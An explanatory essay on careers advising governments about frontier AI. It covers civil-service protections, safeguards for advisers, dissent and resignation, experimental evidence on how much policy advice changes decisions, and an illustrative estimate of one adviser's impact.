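Agencies still may not punish employees on the schedule for whistleblowing or for their politics, but the agencies themselves will enforce that ban instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, according to OPM's announcement of the rule (2026). An official who accuses a superior of retaliation may therefore have to complain to people who work for that superior.

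OPM (2026) says the rule is meant to improve accountability and "democratic responsiveness". Voters choose a president partly to change policy, and an official who quietly obstructs that change is hard to remove under ordinary procedures. The list of positions fits this aim imperfectly. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the schedule, found that many of them involve purchasing, personnel or internal budgets, and that others belong to scientists, including epidemiologists.

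The rule was in force in early December 2026, but several unions and advocacy groups were challenging it in court. One group filed an *Amended Complaint* (2026) three weeks after Trump's order. Bednar thinks the administration may have started with senior managers to win a favourable ruling before adding more people. In October a federal judge in New York rejected the broader claim that the president's constitutional powers let him ignore civil service law when firing people, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*. That ruling doesn't determine whether the schedule will survive, since the schedule relies on an exemption Congress wrote into the law.

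Anyone offered a policy job in a federal agency should ask whether the position is on Schedule Policy/Career. They can't tell from the job title alone, because an agency may have moved only some of its attorneys or analysts. Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, told agencies to record the change on each employee's personnel form, and the accompanying guidance included a sample termination notice.

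### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recusal | An adviser's old employer or investments | A small office may lose its best expert on the subject |
| Disclosure | Outside funding and investments | The adviser keeps the interest, and listeners may ignore it |
| Fixed terms | Pressure from superiors | They protect nobody if a superior can end the term early |
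| A duty to publish | Findings that a company or superior wants to hide | Officials can stretch an exception for secrets |
| Public funding | Dependence on foundations and companies | It increases dependence on politicians |

Public money would address Stretton's complaint about fellows, but it wouldn't have helped Burns, whose post was already publicly funded. A fixed term might not have helped him either. FBI directors have a ten-year term by law, but Trump fired James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Fixed terms can also make industry jobs more attractive, because a tester whose appointment ends in two years has to think about the next employer.

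Disclosure takes little effort, and fellowships could do more of it. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". A fellow could put the source of their salary in their email signature and on any memo about a subject the funder campaigns on. Their boss could then take the funding into account and still use the fellow's help.

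A duty to publish looks most useful for CAISI. Congress could require a summary within, say, 60 days of a model's release. It would list what the centre tested, what it found and what it ran out of time to examine, with dangerous details in a classified annex. Any official who blocked publication would have to give Congress the reason in writing. The Associated Press points out that federal car-safety testers already share crash data with the public. The duty would make a missing report obvious, though it wouldn't stop a president from replacing the director.

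### What to do when superiors ignore advice

An adviser should first find out whether the decision-maker heard the advice. In a large department, someone in between may have softened it or left it out. If the decision-maker did hear it and decided otherwise, that is usually how the system is supposed to work, because the adviser has no authority to decide. The adviser can still put a disagreement on record. A note might read as follows (the case is invented):

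> On 3 March I advised you to wait for the cyberattack results before ending the safety tests. You decided to end the tests now, and I will carry out that decision. I think there is about a 30% chance that the results would have changed your mind. Please keep this note on file. I would like to discuss the decision again when the results arrive on 20 March.

The note gives a probability and, without threatening anyone, sets a date for reopening the question. If an adviser writes such notes every week, people will soon stop reading them.

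Since 1971, diplomats have been able to send formal dissents to the State Department's leaders, who are supposed to reply, and the rules forbid retaliation. These dissents seldom change a decision quickly. In 2016, 51 diplomats sent one urging air strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. The next year, about 1,000 signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

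Britain has a stronger procedure for spending. If a minister wants to spend money and the department's top official considers the spending improper or poor value, the official must ask the minister for a written direction. The government normally publishes the direction, so the minister takes public responsibility for the decision. No similar procedure applies when a minister ignores a test result, unless the decision also involves spending.

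#### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates wrongdoing inside a federal agency. Officials can report a broken law, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety, but an inspector general won't overrule a lawful policy because an adviser thinks it's unwise. A tester would have a strong case if their boss ordered them to falsify a result, but probably not if the boss read the result and approved the model anyway.

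Advisers with classified evidence can take it to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees through approved channels, but showing it to a reporter could be a crime. They should get advice from a lawyer with the right clearance before handing anything over.

Inspectors general are themselves vulnerable to political pressure. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found that the firings broke the law but did not reinstate them.

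Congressional aides have fewer job protections than civil servants and can usually lose their jobs at any time. But they can often move to another member's office and keep working on the same subject, which may be harder for a specialist in a small testing body.

#### Resigning

An adviser who resigns loses their access, so resigning makes most sense when staying would mean taking part in something they consider seriously wrong, or when the public needs to hear what they know. Resigning may not change the decision. Three American diplomats resigned over Iraq in early 2003, and the invasion went ahead.

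Coxon's departure from Anthropic got far more attention than Fall's from CAISI. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who shared Coxon's post. But he worked for a company, resigned weeks after a breach that had already alarmed Congress, and explained what worried him. Fall gave no public reason for leaving, so Congress could not tell from his resignation whether the centre was in trouble.

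An adviser who is thinking of resigning can decide in advance what would make them resign, and record it in a private, dated note. Otherwise each new compromise may seem only slightly worse than the one before. They should also ask a lawyer what they may say after they leave, since people who have held security clearances remain bound by secrecy agreements and may need official approval before they publish.

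## How much difference one adviser can make

An adviser rarely finds out whether a decision would have gone differently without them. Researchers can sometimes find out by advising a randomly chosen group of officials and comparing what they do with what other officials do. Most of these experiments concern small decisions, but they are better evidence than advisers' own stories of success.

### Experiments on advice

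Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails included a story, such as a man's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition software. Others included expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks and webinar sign-ups. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers regard as equally effective. These increases are relative, so a 34% rise would take a 3% click rate to about 4%.

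Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed AI laws, but also if their legislature had more staff and money. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least information may also be the hardest to reach.

While working as an intern for a veterans' caucus in an unnamed state legislature, Zelizer (2018, *Legislating while Learning*) tested whether briefing legislators on a bill made them more likely to cosponsor it. For each of 76 legislators, he picked four of 16 bills about veterans at random and gave a one-to-one briefing on those four. The legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. That difference of 5.4 percentage points (with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10) amounts to roughly 16 extra cosponsorships from about three weeks of meetings. Only six of the 16 bills reached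 the House floor.

One of the bills contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer criticized the bill in his briefings. About 93% of the legislators he hadn't briefed on it voted for it, but support was 17 percentage points lower among those he had. He briefed only about 19 legislators on this bill, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have acted on an outdated warning. An adviser who warns a member about an error in a bill should also tell them when it is corrected.

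In this experiment and a repeat the next year, legislators who shared an office with someone Zelizer had briefed also became more likely to support the bill, an effect nearly 80% as large as that of a briefing. Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, found that members of Congress also take voting cues from trusted colleagues who know a subject better, even across party lines. An aide who briefs one respected member well may therefore influence several votes.

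Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether advice changes what governments do. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors going to a convention and invited them to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of towns in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a mayor's town was sending them by 10 percentage points, which amounts to about 33 extra towns.

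Governments often fail to adopt even policies they have tested themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of letters and emails, for example to get people to pay fines. The cities had kept using a tested version after only 27% of the trials. The results made little difference, as cities adopted 30% of the versions that clearly worked and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one.

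Whether the city had already been sending a similar letter mattered much more. If it had, it adopted the change 67% of the time, compared with 12% when the letter was new. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes. DellaVigna and colleagues also found that cities adopted 33% of the tested versions if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% if that person had left, though this difference could be due to chance.

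Officials can also misread good evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked officials, aid agency staff and researchers to estimate how well development programmes worked, then showed them study results and asked again. The officials started with higher and more confident estimates than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups gave more weight to good news than to bad news and too little weight to how precise a result was. They ended up too certain, giving ranges about 31% narrower than the evidence justified. They handled precision better when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval, so an adviser's memo should probably give the number of trials or people.

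### Aides who change offices

Researchers can't assign congressional aides to members at random, but they can study what happens when aides move between offices. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) used employment records to find members who had employed the same aide. Members who shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, were more alike in how effectively they advanced bills than their party, seniority and committees would predict. Members who shared a senior or policy aide also voted more alike.

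However, similar members may simply hire similar people, and only 12% of these aides had worked for two or more members. *Do State Legislative Staffer Networks Influence Roll-call Voting?* (Landgrave, 2026) found no consistent evidence of the same voting pattern in Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico.

*Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) deals with the hiring problem better by tracking how the output of both offices changes when an aide moves from one to the other. It estimates that personal staff account for at least 40% of the gap in bills written between the more and less productive halves of House offices. That figure covers a whole team of up to 18 people, so one aide's share is much smaller. The paper counts bills introduced, most of which die in committee.

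Kao and Ji found that aides had little effect on the distance between the parties but accounted for about 80% of the ideological differences between offices on less partisan issues. An adviser may therefore have more influence over AI policy while members have no settled party line on it.

### What carries over to AI policy

The experiments compared advice with no advice, but legislators get plenty of advice on frontier AI. In the legislature Zelizer studied, none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so his briefing may have been the only one a member received. A congressional aide who briefs a member on AI competes with company specialists, think tanks and other aides, which probably makes any one briefing less influential.

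The decisions were also much easier than passing an AI law. Reminder letters cost little, and a mayor can order them without anyone's permission. A law on frontier models imposes costs on some of the world's richest companies and needs the support of two chambers and a president, so an adviser could fully persuade their own boss and still see no change in the law.

The finding about existing letters seems more likely to apply, because national agencies also find it easier to change a routine than to start one. An adviser who wants a new safety test might do better adding it to CAISI's existing agreements with developers than proposing a new agency. Tom Kalil did something similar when he put the DARPA project into an Ebola funding request that the White House was sending to Congress anyway.

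None of this shows that advice on AI would do good. The Brazilian mayors heard about a policy that several randomised trials had already tested. Nobody has comparable evidence for licensing frontier models or for leaving them unregulated, so an adviser on AI could be just as persuasive but wrong.

### Four premises and their objections

80,000 Hours made the best-known argument for taking these jobs, first in 2019 and then in revisions and new guides up to 2026. The original article drew on conversations with three senior officials, three other federal employees and three congressional staffers, along with former advisers and researchers. People who have stayed in government may be more likely than those who left to think the work matters, so their agreement is fairly weak evidence.

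#### Governments will matter

In 2019, the idea that governments would help determine how companies develop and use advanced AI was a forecast. Few people would now dispute it, because by the summer of 2026 the US government had made Anthropic cut off two of its models. The current 80,000 Hours guide puts more emphasis on whether governments will act competently. It cites the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which mainly dealt with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths. Deaths kept rising through 2022. AI could similarly change between when a law is drafted and when it is first used.

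Even if governments matter, another job might do more good. In its 2023 revision of the original article, 80,000 Hours recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. It argued that the companies were more relevant in the short term, had fewer senior people, and taught their staff more about AI. It also expected moving from a company into government to be fairly easy, which looks less certain since the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns. A company employee can improve one developer's safety testing but can't set rules for its competitors, so the case for working in government gets stronger as more companies reach the frontier.

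Research is another alternative, though several experts warned 80,000 Hours that much research on AI governance may prove useless. Dickens makes a case for advocacy in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*. He reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, and concluded that too few people were working on communication and on getting policies implemented. Advocates can criticise a minister in public, which an adviser can't do for long, but they can also cause a backlash.

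These jobs depend on one another. An advocate needs an aide who can turn a demand into a clause, and the aide needs research to know what the clause should require. Someone with two job offers should therefore ask which organisation has the greater shortage of competent people, instead of ranking the professions.

#### Few people in government understand AI

80,000 Hours guessed that at least 20 senior posts should go to people who understood advanced AI. If one entrant in ten reached such a post, filling 20 would take 200 entrants. TechCongress and Horizon have together placed more than 200 people, though not all of them work on AI and far fewer hold senior posts.

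An adviser's contribution is the difference between what they achieve and what the next candidate would have achieved in the same job. Suppose a good aide would catch four serious drafting errors a year and the runner-up would catch three. The good aide's contribution is one more error caught a year. It may be smaller still, because the aide would probably have done other useful work without this job.

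This objection is strongest for popular fellowships, where the best rejected applicants may be nearly as good as those accepted. It is weaker where the job would otherwise go unfilled, as may happen at CAISI or in a Republican office in Congress. People who can take one of these less popular jobs are harder to replace.

#### Junior people can have influence

Federal employees gave 80,000 Hours examples of moving or saving large sums, though it couldn't verify them. They said they had stopped harmful policies more often than they had caused very good ones. That fits Zelizer's experience with the flawed bill. A junior aide who reads carefully can stop a harmful policy.

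80,000 Hours also divides the US discretionary budget by the number of officials at each level to show how much money each might influence. Its budget figure of $1.2 trillion works out to $300m for each of the 4,000 political appointees, but the guide gives $425m, which would require a budget of about $1.7 trillion. 80,000 Hours warns that such figures are an upper bound, because the same money is also counted for an official's superiors and subordinates. They are also a poor measure of influence over AI, since an export rule can matter a great deal and cost almost nothing.

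Advanced AI may arrive before a new adviser becomes senior. 80,000 Hours estimates that federal employees in Washington spend, on average, 6% of their careers in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of career officials. That is less than two years of a 30-year career, usually near the end. Promotion is much faster in Congress. Kao and Ji found that the average House aide holds a job title for 1.3 years and leaves Congress after a little more than two, so someone who stays can soon be among the more experienced staff.

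80,000 Hours described three routes for government careers in 2023. People can work their way up, become specialists who move in and out of government, or take a job because it offers immediate influence. It didn't recommend planning a career around the third route, which depends on an opportunity turning up. But that route looks better for someone who is already an expert if the main decisions will come within a few years. Dean Ball wrote much of the AI Action Plan during only about four months in the White House.

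#### Policy windows reward people already inside

People inside government can act as soon as an opportunity arises. In *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, a post for 80,000 Hours, Gertler (2026) tells readers to be ready for one, but also warns that some roles are much more promising than others. *The US AI policy landscape* likewise says that where someone works "matters enormously". But nobody can be sure in advance which office will matter. An expert on consumer protection, for example, might have had nothing to do in June 2026, when the government used export controls.

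A window also gives an adviser less time to notice a mistake, and a bad law is harder to correct than a bad report. 80,000 Hours lists three kinds of harm that advisers may do by accident:

- **Politicising safety.** If voters come to see AI safety as one party's project, the other party has a reason to undo it.
- **False reassurance.** A weak testing requirement can let a minister tell the public that somebody is dealing with the danger.
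- **Blocking useful technology.** A delay to a model that finds software flaws, for example, could leave those flaws open for longer.

People who expect powerful AI can still disagree about whether to regulate it. In 80,000 Hours' *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), Ball says that some form of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will very likely arrive in under 20 years. He also takes seriously the risk of people using AI to develop biological weapons. Yet he opposes regulating AI for now. If he is right, many of the advisers who want strict rules are doing harm, and if they are right, Ball may be the one doing harm. So even a well-informed, well-meaning adviser can't assume that their influence is good, and should take particular care with measures that a later government couldn't undo.

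These harms are a good reason for advisers to show a proposal to a knowledgeable opponent before there is a chance to adopt it, while there is still time to change it. Staying out of government doesn't prevent the harms, since someone less careful may take the job.

### Whether AI will do the analysis

AI may soon do much of an adviser's analytical work. In December 2026 Ben Wilson of the forecasting platform Metaculus published *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

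An aide who wants to know whether a bill will pass by March can therefore use software to get a forecast about as good as a professional's. But the aide still has to choose the question. Forecasting contests use questions with clear answers and a closing date, whereas a senator may ask whether a bill is "any good". The aide has to work out what that means to the senator and which facts would change their vote. In Epoch AI's November tests, models still struggled to pick out the key findings in research, though they could improve at this quickly.

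Legislators already have more information than they can use, and Zelizer notes that they often don't know which of it to trust. AI will add more, because any lobbyist can now produce a competent briefing on every clause of a bill. This could make a trusted adviser who has checked the claims more valuable, and one who mainly summarises documents less valuable. If one aide with good software can do the research of three, offices may also hire fewer juniors, which would leave fewer ways to start a career in advising.

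### An illustrative estimate

The chance that one person changes an important decision for the better is roughly the product of four probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person gets a relevant post in time | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| A major AI decision reaches that post while they hold it | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Their advice changes the decision, compared with the next candidate's | 0.5% | 3% | 15% |
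| The change lasts and does good | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Product** | **1 in 100,000** | **about 1 in 900** | **about 1 in 30** |

The middle estimate is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.00108.

The product of the four high estimates is 3,240 times the product of the four low ones. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because all four factors are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. If they are independent and each is roughly lognormal (so that errors multiply instead of adding), the combined range is about 80-fold.

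The most uncertain factor is whether the advice changes the decision. Its range is 30-fold, compared with sixfold for each of the first two factors and threefold for the last, and it accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty in the product. The experiments don't narrow that range much. Advice had effects of 5 to 10 percentage points in them, but the decisions were easy and the comparison was with no advice at all. Someone advising on AI faces harder decisions, and if they didn't take the job, another competent person usually would. So someone choosing between jobs would learn more by asking how the office makes decisions and who else applied than by refining a forecast of when Congress will act.

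The table leaves out the chance that a changed decision does harm. If a changed decision has a 40% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing equally large harm, the net figure is 10%, and the expected benefit falls by three-quarters. If harm is more likely than good, the expected benefit is negative, and an adviser who has a better post or is more persuasive can expect to do more harm.

If 200 people each had an independent 1 in 900 chance of changing an important decision for the better, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one of them did. In practice many of them would compete for the same posts, so the true figure would be lower. 80,000 Hours doesn't use such numbers, but it also expects the typical person on this path to have little social impact, and recommends the career because a few may have a great deal.

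### Who fits these jobs

These jobs suit people who can explain a technical point briefly to someone in a hurry, and who don't mind if that person takes the credit. An adviser needs to get on with colleagues who have other priorities, and to keep helping a boss who has just rejected their advice. 80,000 Hours considers relationship-building as important as knowledge of the subject. It says networking and status count for a lot in Washington, and suggests that people who find that draining consider research or technical work instead.

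The working conditions put off many capable people. The average House aide earned a little under $45,000 a year in Kao and Ji's data for 2016 to 2022, often for long hours. An election or a new boss can end the job at short notice, and advisers then have to rebuild their working relationships. 80,000 Hours also warns that burnout is unusually common.

Advising probably won't suit someone who needs to see results, because an adviser may work on a law for three years and never learn whether it helped. People who want to argue in public for a particular policy would be happier in advocacy, as would those so sure of the right policy that they would struggle to give a minister the best arguments against it.

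A strong researcher who dislikes meetings may do more for AI policy by producing a good test or definition that advisers can use than by advising. Someone with ordinary technical skills may be an excellent adviser if they write clearly, notice what a document leaves out and stay calm in a crisis.

To find out which of these descriptions fits them, people could spend a weekend writing a one-page memo on a real AI bill for a particular legislator, then ask someone who has worked in a legislature to criticise it. An internship or a fellowship is a better test, because it shows how a person reacts when an office ignores a memo they worked hard on.
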